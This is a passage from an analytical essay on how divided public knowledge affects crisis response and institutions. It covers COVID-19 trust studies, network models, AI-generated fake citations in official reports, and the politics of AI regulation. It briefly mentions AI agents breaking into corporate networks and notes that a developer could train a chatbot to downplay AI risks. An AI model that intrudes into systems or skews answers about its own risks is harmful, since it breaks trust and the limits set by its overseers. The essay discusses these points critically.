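In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues tried to explain why some of 177 countries and territories had far more infections than others between January 2020 and September 2021. Official counts miss many infections, so they used estimates based on deaths, hospital records and reported cases. They adjusted these for conditions that policy can do little about in a crisis, such as season, altitude, national income and population density. Then they tested 28 other factors one at a time, including scores for pandemic preparedness, health-care capacity, corruption and trust.

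The preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infections, but trust did. Infection rates were lower in countries where more people trusted the government, and in countries where more people said in surveys that most people can be trusted. Bollyky and colleagues calculated what would have happened if these associations were causal and every country had at least Denmark's level of trust. Infections worldwide would have been 12.9% lower with Danish trust in government (uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%) and 40.3% lower with Danish trust in other people (24.3% to 51.4%).

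If a lack of common knowledge had been a serious obstacle, one would expect the figure for trust in other people to be larger, as it is. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that people who follow health guidance may expect others in their community to do the same. They didn't measure those expectations, so this is only suggestive evidence that people faced the farmers' problem.

Some of Bollyky and colleagues' other findings fit poorly with the argument about public epistemics. Trust in science had no significant association with infections, although worsening public epistemics should damage confidence in experts. It is also unclear how trust might have affected infections. In richer countries, more trusting populations had higher vaccine coverage, but trust was already associated with infections in the first ten months, before vaccines were available. Smartphone data showed that people reduced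 their movements more in countries with less corruption, but the study reports no such association with trust.

The study compares countries, not people, and Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design it to identify causes. Countries with little trust between people also tend to have high income inequality and corrupt governments. Inequality might produce both the distrust and the infections, in which case raising trust alone would reduce infections by much less than the estimated 40.3%. Even with trust included, the analysis left 60.6% of the variation in infections unexplained.

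Incomplete data are another difficulty. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries recorded their infections and deaths more completely. A badly prepared country may therefore appear to have had fewer infections and deaths than it did. Bollyky and colleagues used models to correct for under-reporting, but a model can't fully replace missing records. This casts more doubt on their finding that preparedness made no difference than on their finding about trust.

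Finally, the study measured trust, and low trust is not the same thing as fragmentation.

### Party and deaths in the United States

Within a single country, researchers can compare individuals. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) linked the deaths of 538,159 people aged 25 or over in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter records from 2017. They used the deaths from 2018 and 2019 to predict how many Republicans and Democrats in each county and age group would have died without a pandemic, and counted deaths above that prediction as excess deaths.

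| Period | Republican excess deaths | Democratic excess deaths | Gap, adjusted for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before all adults could get a vaccine (March 2020 to March 2021) | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| After all adults could get a vaccine (April to December 2021) | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

The first gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The second gap means the Republican excess death rate was 43% higher than the Democratic rate.

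The timing is the best evidence that attitudes to vaccines contributed to the gap in death rates. If Republican voters had been less healthy to begin with, they should have died at a higher rate in the first year too. The gap was also largest in counties with low vaccination rates and close to zero where rates were highest. But Wallace and colleagues had no record of who was vaccinated or what anyone died of. They acknowledge that party may be a proxy for other risks, such as existing illness, poverty or lack of health insurance, and that these may have mattered more once new variants such as Delta arrived.

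The gap in excess death rates also varied by state and age. Nearly all of it was in Ohio. In Florida, Republicans did not have a significantly higher excess death rate over the pandemic as a whole. Republicans had the higher rate among people aged 75 and over, Democrats had it among people aged 65 to 74, and there was no significant difference among younger adults. Beliefs about vaccines alone do not easily explain why the gap reversed among people aged 65 to 74. The difference between the states may partly be due to how party affiliation was determined, because Florida voters register with a party, while Wallace and colleagues classified Ohio voters by the primary elections they had voted in.

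The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier working paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the same researchers estimated the gap after vaccines at 10.4 percentage points, or 153% of the Democratic rate. The published gap is about a quarter smaller in percentage points, but the relative gap fell by much more because the published estimate of Democratic excess deaths is far higher. The published estimate replaces the 153% figure, but the timing of the gap is the same in both versions.

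The results of county studies depend heavily on the period and places studied. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* covers February 2020 to February 2021. In the first three months, the virus mainly affected Democratic-leaning urban counties with international connections. From October 2020, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask mandates had death rates up to three times as high as those in Democratic-leaning counties, even after adjustments for several kinds of social vulnerability. Most people could not yet get a vaccine. For the same months, Wallace and colleagues found no significant gap between individual Republicans and Democrats in the two states they studied.

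The findings may differ because the studies cover different states and use different methods. But they would also be compatible if local rules and neighbours' behaviour mattered more at that stage than a person's own beliefs. A Democrat in a county where few people wore masks was exposed to the same virus as everyone else there. That would be a failure of collective action in the strict sense, because some people would be harmed by a decision that others made. It would also resemble the blocking vote, since any governor could refuse a mandate whatever the rest of the country thought.

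A similar pattern appeared in Brazil, where then-president Jair Bolsonaro played down the pandemic. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found that municipalities with a higher vote for Bolsonaro tended to have higher peaks of excess deaths. This suggests that the pattern is not peculiar to American parties, but the finding is another correlation between places and cannot show which residents died.

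### Separating beliefs from party

An experiment by Sahil Loomba and colleagues provides evidence about causes. In September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public, they surveyed 8,000 people in the UK and the US (Dunning, *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*, Imperial College London). In each country, 3,000 people saw vaccine misinformation that had circulated widely on social media that summer, and a randomly assigned control group of 1,000 saw accurate information.

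Before seeing misinformation, 54.1% of participants in the UK and 42.5% in the US said they would definitely accept a vaccine. Exposure to it lowered these figures by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US. Misinformation that sounded scientific was more strongly associated with a loss of willingness. People who trusted scientists and health authorities were apparently no better protected than anyone else, so general trust in experts seems a weaker defence than one might hope.

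Because the experiment randomly assigned what participants saw, it supports the causal claim that misinformation made people less willing to say they would take a vaccine. It doesn't show how many later refused one, and participants stated their intentions in September 2020, before a vaccine was available. Heidi Larson, who led the study, said that it could not reproduce a real social media platform, where people choose what to read and see corrections as well as falsehoods.

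The experiment also only weakly supports the claim that misinformation prevented a collective response. Researchers estimated at the time that at least 55% of people would have to accept a vaccine to reach herd immunity, when enough people are immune that the virus can't spread easily. Definite acceptance was below that figure in both countries before anyone saw the misinformation. But about 30% of people in each country were unsure and leaned towards accepting, and their eventual decisions mattered far more than a six-point change in the share who would definitely accept.

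No study here follows the whole sequence from misinformation to belief to vaccine refusal to death. Loomba and colleagues provide causal evidence for the beginning of it, and Wallace and colleagues found a correlation between party and death at the end. A Republican might have refused a vaccine because he believed it was dangerous, or because refusing had become a sign of party loyalty. Better information could change his mind in the first case, but in the second he might already know that the vaccine was safe. Wallace and colleagues adjusted for age and state, and checked their results with further adjustments for county, so neither age nor place is likely to explain the whole gap in deaths between the parties. But they had no way to tell whether people refused out of belief or loyalty.

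Some research on the sources people use comes closer to separating the effect of information from that of party loyalty. *The health costs of losing political representation* (2025) cites a study of the impact of the conservative channel Fox News on physical distancing during the pandemic. An effect of the channel itself would point to information and not just party membership. The same paper cites smartphone data showing that Republican counties distanced less and later had more infections and deaths, but this comparison doesn't separate information from loyalty.

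The health gap may also have causes older than the pandemic. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (2026) found that ideology became a better predictor of Americans' health during the 2010s, but its relationship with mortality was consistently significant only after 2020. If conservatives' health was already getting relatively worse, vaccine refusal probably explains less of the later difference in deaths than the timing alone suggests.

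On balance, the pandemic is weaker evidence for either mechanism than for the claim that division can make a disaster deadlier. Each person decided separately whether to be vaccinated, so refusal harmed people without any failure of common knowledge or any veto. Deep division did not prevent the United States government from offering vaccines to every adult within about 13 months of the pandemic's start, but it may well have reduced the number of people who took them.

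### How sparse communication can help

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that sharing information, despite the advantages described so far, can also lead a whole community to abandon a correct view.

He begins with four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that might be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on whichever treatment seems better, so only the last two test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests happen to give results that count slightly against it, each with a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

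If the researchers share their results, all four update on both tests, and their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody then thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again, and no new evidence can correct the mistake. The chance of such bad luck is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But if the most optimistic researcher had not known her colleague's result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56. She would have run another test and might have discovered the error.

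Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In one, the researchers formed a ring and each heard only from the two on either side. In another, they all heard from one another. The ring was more likely to settle on the better treatment, but the fully connected group was faster. When he tested every possible network of up to six researchers, sparse networks were generally more reliable and dense ones generally faster. In a sparse network, a run of misleading results affects only a few researchers, and the others carry on testing.

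The same thing can happen when people learn from what others say. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People each draw three marbles in private, then take turns announcing which colour they think is more common. Someone who draws two blue and one red after three people have announced "red" should also say "red". So should the people after her, and no one learns of her evidence for blue. A group of perfectly rational people can therefore end up wrong even though their combined draws point to the right answer. Experiments largely confirm that groups lose information in this way. Someone who insists on announcing her own draw may be more likely to be wrong, but she helps everyone after her by sharing her evidence.

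Diversity also helps when circumstances change. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) presents a model in which better communication can leave a society too uniform to notice that its old solution has stopped working. Separate communities joined by a few weak links do better because they stay varied enough for one to find the new solution, which can then spread to the others. If AI makes people's beliefs more alike, as some of the evidence on homogenisation suggests, these models imply that a little more separation might be good for society.

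This is a serious objection to treating all division as harmful, but the models support it less than they first seem to. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that the benefits of sparse communication depend on the model's settings. Zollman accepts in a 2025 review that the value of diversity depends critically on how hard the problem is. If one treatment is obviously better, individuals will find it by themselves and separation merely slows them down. The objection has some experimental support. Limiting what people learned from one another sometimes improved a group's performance on hard search problems, but nobody has run such an experiment on a whole society.

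Sparse communication also differs from fragmentation. In Zollman's 2007 model, researchers believe every result they receive, whoever sent it, so news of a success slowly reaches everyone on the ring. He recommends limiting information only as long as the network stays connected. Fragmented groups may receive one another's results instantly and dismiss them. In other models that Zollman reviews, trust develops within communities but breaks down between them, which leads to polarisation. More contact does not reliably fix this. Zollman found in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012) that it only sometimes helps a group reach agreement and truth.

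### When division protects and when it prevents action

Divided beliefs are most useful while a question is still open. In the town whose only laboratory missed the lead in the water, a second laboratory with different equipment, run by people who doubted the first, would have given the residents a chance to discover the problem. This works only if the laboratories test the water independently, there is time to compare their results, and the residents are willing to change their minds when one laboratory turns out to be right.

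Once the presence of lead in the water is beyond reasonable doubt, people learn little from continued division, and the harm it does grows. If half the town still refuses to pay for new pipes, all the town's children keep drinking the water. Delay matters even more in an epidemic, where the danger grows while people argue. Zollman likewise says of his networks that whether reliability is worth the loss of speed depends on the problem.

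A veto can also protect people. If the warning in the split society had been false, group B would have prevented an expensive mistake. But the veto helps filter out false warnings only if group B is more likely to reject them than true ones. If group B rejects every warning from the other side, whether its veto does more good than harm depends on how often the warnings are true and how much harm a missed danger does compared with a false alarm. For rare catastrophes, a missed danger can do so much more harm that rejecting every warning is a bad policy even if most are wrong.

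A society can benefit from disagreement during an investigation and still act together afterwards if its members accept some way of ending the investigation. In a town divided over whether its water contains lead, for example, both sides might agree to trust a third laboratory. Without such an agreement, the town may have many laboratories and still drink contaminated water, because each result convinces only the people who already believed it.

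## How institutions lose the ability to know and respond

Societies usually rely on institutions such as regulators, courts and health departments to settle disputes about facts. Degraded public epistemics can make it harder for these institutions to detect a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision, which normally means getting people to follow it. Failure at an early stage also wastes an institution's competence at later ones. For example, a council that wrongly believes its pipes are clean won't replace them, even if it is able to.

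### Harms that nobody reports

Many regulators learn of problems from complaints. *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) explains how targeted advertising can stop people from complaining while the harm continues.

The people who complain about an advert are seldom the people it hurts. A financial adviser reports a fraudulent tax scheme that would not have fooled her, or a teacher reports a fashion advert that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. They see these adverts because they read the same newspapers as the people at risk. Online, a platform chooses adverts for each user, so the adviser never sees the tax scheme, and the people who see it are those least likely to recognise the fraud.

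To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people see a harmful advert in a newspaper, 1% of them recognise the harm, and 1% of those complain. The regulator gets ten complaints. If the advertiser instead shows it online to 5,000 vulnerable people, only 0.1% of whom recognise the harm, and the same 1% of those complain, the regulator can expect 0.05 complaints, or one for every twenty such campaigns. The advert may harm just as many people as before, but to the regulator the problem would seem to have gone away.

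Harms of omission are even harder to notice. A woman who never sees adverts for well-paid jobs can't tell that anything is missing unless she knows what other people see.

Milano and colleagues use "epistemic fragmentation" for this inability to see what others see. Their sense is narrow, because it involves no distrust or disagreement. It also differs from a filter bubble, in which a person sees too little variety. Someone could see a wide range of adverts and still not know what her neighbours see.

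Regulators can monitor adverts without waiting for complaints. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, for example, has used avatars that pose as children to find out what adverts a child would see. But Milano and colleagues point out that such monitoring is expensive and requires a regulator to know in advance which groups to check. The platforms hold the full record of who saw what, and they sometimes resist outsiders' attempts to reconstruct it. When The Markup, an investigative news organisation, set out to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that recorded their adverts, Facebook moved to shut the project down on privacy grounds.

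This is a good explanation of how harms could escape notice, but Milano and colleagues do not measure how many do. They wrote about advertising, but expected the same problem wherever software personalises what people see. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* extends the idea to individual predictions in fields such as health care and insurance.

The argument applies even more strongly to chatbots than to adverts, because chatbot answers are private. If a chatbot gave bad advice about medicines only to people who described their symptoms in a certain way, the company might find the pattern in its logs, but a regulator would have to rely on the company to report it.

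### Overloaded offices

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, treats government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, people send demands and information to institutions through votes, comments, petitions, lawsuits and everyday contact. In the processing stage, institutions weigh these and decide. In the feedback stage, they publish their decisions and reasons, so that people can contest mistakes or change what they ask for next. The loop can fail even when each stage works tolerably well, if what people send in no longer affects what officials decide.

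The main processing risk described in the draft is congestion. Writing to an agency has always taken effort, which limits how many people write. AI removes most of that effort, so one person can now produce thousands of different, plausible comments or appeals for almost nothing, and many agencies are legally required to process whatever arrives. Everyone who wants an agency's attention then has a reason to send more, which makes the queue longer for all of them.

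In the draft's clearest real case of congestion, activists coordinated a flood of public records requests after the 2020 US election, and jurisdictions such as Maricopa County had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. The case didn't involve AI, but it shows that a flood of requests can hurt an agency. It is reasonable to infer from AI's low cost that it will bring more and bigger floods, but this is still an inference.

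Even an accurate filter can leave an office with more submissions than it can read. Suppose an office can read 2,000 submissions and normally gets 1,500, and a campaign adds 48,500 written by AI. The office installs a filter that removes 95% of the AI-written submissions and mistakenly removes 5% of the real ones. It still has 3,850 to read, nearly twice its capacity, and it has discarded submissions from 75 citizens. A stricter filter would shorten the queue but discard more real submissions. The office could instead demand complicated forms or charge for priority, but that favours people with money and professional help.

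An agency could use AI to read the submissions. A consultation collects arguments rather than votes, so if 50,000 letters make the same three arguments, a language model could quickly summarise them. The draft accepts that agencies can do this, but warns that the sorting system's errors would then determine who gets heard.

*How AI Threatens Democracy* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) explains that elected officials have long used their mail to learn which constituents care most about an issue. Opinion polls show what people think on average, but they are a weaker guide to who feels strongly. When a letter takes almost no effort to write, a large pile of mail may come from thousands of worried voters or from one person with a chatbot. Software can help officials process the mail, but it can't restore the information that letters used to give about who cares. An official who ignores the pile also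 ignores any worried voters who wrote, much as the liar's dividend lets a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

A flood of submissions can congest an institution even if every submission is accurate, nobody holds a false belief, and no two groups disagree. AI can therefore weaken institutions directly through congestion, and evidence that it does would not support the claim that divided beliefs weaken them.

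At the feedback stage, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* focuses on decisions that nobody can check. A court can cross-examine an official about why she refused somebody a benefit, but an AI system's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision. The system may also make too many decisions for anyone to review individually, and trade secrecy may prevent investigators from examining the model. People who can't find out why a decision went against them have little chance of correcting a mistake, and the agency may never learn that it made one. The draft also warns that governments may import a developer's values along with its model and come to depend less on their citizens, but these dangers affect the distribution of power more than public knowledge.

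### Official documents with invented sources

AI has also made it easier for governments to mislead themselves. A language model can produce a convincing reference to a source that doesn't exist, and checking references takes much longer than generating them.

In May 2025, the White House published its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. The news outlet NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies cited in the report did not appear to exist. The report named Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, as first author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents. She told NOTUS that it was not a real paper that she or her colleagues had worked on.

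The White House blamed "formatting issues" and published a new version within hours. NOTUS compared the two versions and found that the new one replaced five of the seven references with completely different ones and the other two with real studies by the same authors. It linked to a news article on a similar topic in place of the paper attributed to Keyes. The replacement is more revealing than the original error because, if officials can change the source that quickly and keep the claim, the source was probably not their reason for making it.

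*MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected* (KFF Health News, 2025) noted that the White House did not confirm that anyone had used AI. However, *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* finding that dozens of the MAHA report's footnotes contained a marker typical of citations generated with OpenAI's software. The marker is strong evidence that somebody used AI to compile footnotes, but weaker evidence that AI invented the seven missing studies.

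South Africa's government responded to a similar discovery by starting again. It published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. News24 journalists then found invented sources in the draft, and according to George, at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, withdrew it on 26 April. He said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the policy's credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). He thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them (CNA, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*). The withdrawal was formally gazetted on 12 June (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026).

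The cabinet approved the old draft for public comment in March 2026. Malatsi has since promised to submit a new one to the cabinet by the end of the financial year in March 2027, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). A few bad references will therefore have delayed the country by about a year, even though most of the citations may have been sound.

The third case is ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. George writes that outside researchers found AI-generated or otherwise erroneous references in its reports on cyber threats. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in a single report, or about 5%, were incorrect. The agency later corrected some of its links. An incorrect footnote may be only a broken link, so this case is the weakest evidence of the three for invented research.

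In all three cases, the institutions' own reviewers missed the errors, and the free press and independent researchers found them. Public scrutiny worked as intended, but nobody can know how many other documents contain errors that have gone unnoticed.

It is also unclear how often an invented source changes a decision. George's best example is an American court's binding ruling that relied on nonexistent cases and was later vacated by an appeals court. She points out that a threat assessment gets no such review if officials act on it at once. She also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o invented about one in five of its citations, and more on specialised topics than on familiar ones. That model is now several generations old, and George reports that systems which link to retrieved sources fabricate less. But a lower error rate would be of limited reassurance if the remaining errors were mostly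 in obscure subjects, where few reviewers know the literature well enough to notice them.

The White House replaced its references and carried on, while South Africa admitted the failure and lost a year. Officials elsewhere may conclude that they are better off not admitting such failures.

### Official facts that arrive too late

An institution can detect a problem, choose the right response and still fail because people don't believe its announcements or have already acted on other information. The 2024 riots in Britain are the standard example.

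In July 2024, a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, a town in north-west England. According to Seger, false stories about his identity spread before officials released the facts, fuelling incitement to violence against Muslims and migrants, and a summer of unrest followed.

Timing matters here because an official statement that comes late has to not only inform people but also displace a story they have already repeated to their friends. Officials need time to check what they say, since a mistake would make people trust them less the next time, while somebody who invents an identity for a suspect can spread it without checking anything.

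In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, calling for surrender. The video was crude, and the government's quick rebuttal worked. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* still counts the video as harmful, because rebutting it took up officials' attention in the first weeks of Russia's invasion.

Seger's account of Southport gives a sequence of events, but it doesn't establish that making the facts available earlier would have prevented the riots. Some rioters may have wanted a reason to riot and might have found another. She also doesn't attribute the fabricated stories to AI. AI could add speed and volume, along with apparent evidence such as a convincing photograph or a witness's voice.

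In a report for the National Preparedness Commission, Sara Khan concluded that bad-faith actors increasingly exploit weakening trust to deepen divisions and worsen crises (summarised in Crest Advisory, 2026). She relied on published material, 12 interviews and two expert roundtables, so her conclusion is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

### Four hypothetical crises

The most systematic British work on the subject also relies on experts' judgement. In September 2025, the think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which is part of the Alan Turing Institute, brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government. They developed four hypothetical crises:

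- the run on British banks described earlier;
- the far-right chemical attack described earlier, which deepfakes blame on a minority community;
- a breakdown of the legal system, as AI corrupts digital records and courts can no longer verify evidence;
- an attack on essential services by a foreign technological superpower, which uses its control of digital infrastructure as leverage over the UK.

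For each crisis, the organisers mapped how citizens, hostile actors, governments, platforms and service providers would affect one another. They then added possible interventions to the maps to see where these would help most. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) describes both scenario mapping and red-teaming, in which participants look for weaknesses as an adversary would, as routine in national security.

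The banking scenario shows most clearly how a correct decision can fail in execution. When confidence in the banks is already low, small but real thefts from accounts come to light. A story spreads that the banks are covering something up, so people see official reassurance as part of the cover-up. When one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, the public takes the rescue as proof that the system is collapsing. Each measure makes the panic worse, even though the government was right to take it.

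Scenarios like these show how a failure could unfold, but not how likely it is. Detail can mislead, since each added step makes a story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. If a crisis needs five steps, each with a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the full sequence has only about a 17% chance of happening. Other sequences could produce a similar crisis, so the low probability of one sequence doesn't show that the danger is small.

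Seger says that earlier exercises of this kind predicted communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics like those in Southport. That is some reason to take the method seriously, but to judge how well it predicts, we would also need to know how many of the scenarios did not happen.

### Whether the institutions failed first

Most of the argument so far has been that bad information weakens institutions. In *The actual epistemic crisis* (2026), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow argues the reverse, that weak institutions lead to bad information. He regards AI's effect on public knowledge as an "opportunistic infection" in a body that was already ill.

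Doctorow begins by noting that people's lives depend on more technical questions than anyone could learn to answer, such as whether a food additive is safe or a car's brakes will work. People therefore rely on expert agencies that gather evidence, deliberate in public and make rules. Citizens who can't check the chemistry can still check whether a regulator's staff used to work for the companies they regulate. Doctorow thinks agencies now fail this check too often, and cites the American drug regulator's failure over the opioid OxyContin and other failures over tobacco and climate change. People who stopped trusting such agencies had good evidence for doing so.

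Doctorow explains the success of AI fakes in the same way. A fraudulent call from "your bank" is believable because real banks phone customers and demand personal details before explaining why. Fake celebrity endorsements of cryptocurrencies work because real celebrities have endorsed them.

Doctorow's argument is a useful correction to accounts that treat distrust as a public illness. People who distrust a dishonest agency are right to do so, and a campaign that restored their confidence in it would make their beliefs less accurate. But his evidence is a list of agency failures. It shows that people had reasons for distrust, but not how much of their distrust came from those reasons. His account also explains general distrust better than it explains partisan differences in trust. American Republicans and Democrats had the same drug regulator during the pandemic. If its record were the main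 cause of distrust, both parties would probably have lost confidence in vaccines to a similar degree.

Political scientists have long debated whether governments lose trust by performing badly or perform badly because people don't trust them. Comparing countries can't easily settle the question. The association Bollyky and colleagues found between trust and lower infection rates, for example, could arise because trusted governments get more cooperation or because competent governments earn more trust. Surveys within a country have a similar weakness, since people who dislike the government may rate its hospitals badly regardless of how good they are.

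Better evidence comes from cases where only one thing changes at first, either the information people see or the institution's performance. In Loomba and colleagues' vaccine experiment, all the participants had the same health authorities, but those who saw misinformation became less willing to accept a vaccine. False information can therefore reduce cooperation even when an institution's performance stays the same. South Africa's withdrawn policy began with a real failure by a government department, but researchers would need to know how much people trusted the department before and after to use the case as evidence for Doctorow's direction. The 2019 rumours about Metro Bank involved both false information and a real problem, because a fall in the bank's share price made the rumours more credible.

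Both directions can operate at once. A health department that people distrust gets fewer reports of illness and fewer answers to its questions. It then responds late to the next outbreak, which gives people a new reason to distrust it. Suppose that each point of lost performance costs b points of trust, and each point of lost trust costs d points of performance. If an outside shock lowers performance by one point, the total loss of performance, after the effects have gone round and round, is

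1 + bd + (bd)² + … = 1 / (1 − bd)

as long as bd is less than 1. If b and d are both 0.5, the total loss is about 1.3 points, so the loop adds little. If both are 0.9, it is about 5.3 points. If bd reaches 1, the decline continues until something outside the loop stops it. These values are invented, and real institutions have ways to recover that the formula leaves out, such as elections, new leadership or a visible success.

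The formula shows why the order of events matters less than it seems. AI can start the loop from either side, by spreading a false rumour about a sound agency or by filling an agency's own report with invented studies. Even if Doctorow is right that the agencies were failing long before AI, it could still do great damage, because a small shock leads to a large loss in a society where the loop is already strong.

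## What division does to the governance of AI

If AI divides people over how dangerous it is, it weakens society's ability to regulate it, and badly regulated AI may then do more damage to public knowledge. Yang and colleagues similarly warn at the end of their paper that it may be critical to act before the capacity to deal with such risks erodes.

This loop has four links:

1. Damaged public epistemics leave people confused or divided about the risks of AI.
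2. Because of this division, governments write weak rules or write them late.
3. Under weak rules, companies release riskier systems.
4. Those systems damage public epistemics further.

Like the loop between trust and institutional performance, this one adds little unless its links are strong, and a single weak link is enough to keep the added damage small. In an example with invented numbers, one unit of damage grows to about 1.7 units if each link passes on 80% of any change, but only to about 1.05 if the first link instead passes on 10%.

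The fourth link relies on the evidence about chatbots and fakes, which is good for effects on individuals but limited for effects on whole populations. There is little direct evidence for the third link. AI agents broke into corporate computer networks in 2026, when the United States had few binding rules on AI, but stricter rules might not have prevented this. Competition between developers could also lead to risky releases, whatever the public believes. The first two links are easier to test, using polls and the year's policy record.

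### Doubt as a political tool

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, anticipated the beginning of the loop in two 2018 papers on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. In his institute's *October Newsletter*, Baum describes the first paper as covering the problem and the second as covering the solutions.

The first paper, by Baum, is about scepticism as a political tool. Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand superintelligence better, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims, such as avoiding regulation. His main precedent is the tobacco industry, which responded to evidence linking smoking to cancer by promoting the idea that the science was unsettled. This doubt was enough for the companies to argue against regulation without proving that smoking was safe.

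Baum gave four reasons why this strategy could work even better for AI:

- The people who understand the technology best are often the people building it, so many of the most credible experts have something to lose from restrictions.
- Many AI researchers were already sincere sceptics, partly because earlier excitement about AI had ended in disappointment and funding cuts. A company could quote them without paying them.
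- Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would be catastrophic, so the uncertainty is hard to remove.
- Some of the companies developing AI also run the search engines and social networks where people learn about it.

The last reason has become more important since 2018 because people now ask AI their questions directly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% of American adults had used AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot before the 2026 midterm elections, or planned to. A developer could train its chatbot to play down the risks of AI, but that possibility is not evidence that any company has done so.

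In 2018, Baum saw only hints of politicised scepticism about superintelligence, and no advertising campaigns. He accepted that the sceptics might be right.

His second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, gives priority to stopping false claims before they spread, because psychologists have found that people rarely give up false beliefs once they hold them. This is sensible advice about tobacco, where the facts are clear, but it is harder to apply to superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. Somebody has to decide which claims are false, and a campaign against "misinformation" could easily suppress a reasonable minority view.

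### Three kinds of disagreement

Doubt about AI risk can come from honest disagreement between experts, from an organised campaign or from a conflict of interest. All three can produce the same public statement, so readers need other evidence to tell them apart.

If the disagreement is honest, researchers with nothing to gain should appear on both sides. They should say the same things in private as in public, and new evidence should change some of their minds. Even with a careful survey, it is hard to establish whether a disagreement is honest. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 possible harms from AI. The voters thought the harms more likely and more severe than the experts did, and more of them wanted AI development to slow down. Gruetzemacher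 and colleagues could not tell whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts were playing down risks they might be causing. The experts may also not have been typical, since only 120 of the 8,000 invited took part.

The two groups also disagreed less than it first appears. Both thought existential harms were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage. More than half of each group wanted treaties, intergovernmental organisations or NGOs to manage the risks.

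An organised campaign leaves records, such as payments to spokespeople or shared scripts. The most damning records are internal documents in which a company accepts a danger that its publicity denies. Baum cites ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity cast doubt on it. Without such records, a shared argument is not enough to show that sceptics are coordinating, since they may have read the same book.

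People have a conflict of interest whenever they would gain from others believing what they say, even if they are sincere. Across an industry, this would show up as a correlation between people's financial stakes and their stated views. A conflict of interest justifies checking a claim but is a poor reason to reject it. People who warn about AI can have conflicts of interest too. For example, a company with expensive safety procedures might welcome rules that impose the same costs on its rivals. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence are deliberately used for political ends, and that governments have concentrated on speculative future systems.

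Statements are more informative when they go against the speaker's interests. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that leaders of companies developing the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Their call makes it harder to dismiss the danger as an invention of the industry's opponents. It doesn't prove the danger is real, since a slowdown that applied to everyone might suit the companies already in the lead.

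### What Americans agree on

Several polls from 2026 suggest that the public is not split over whether to regulate AI. If so, doubt or confusion about AI is probably not what is holding back regulation.

Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adult citizens in February and March. Labow reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October, whose 4,506 respondents included 3,526 registered voters. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) covers a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports results from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in the autumn.

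| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI in the US is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Support stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | CNA |
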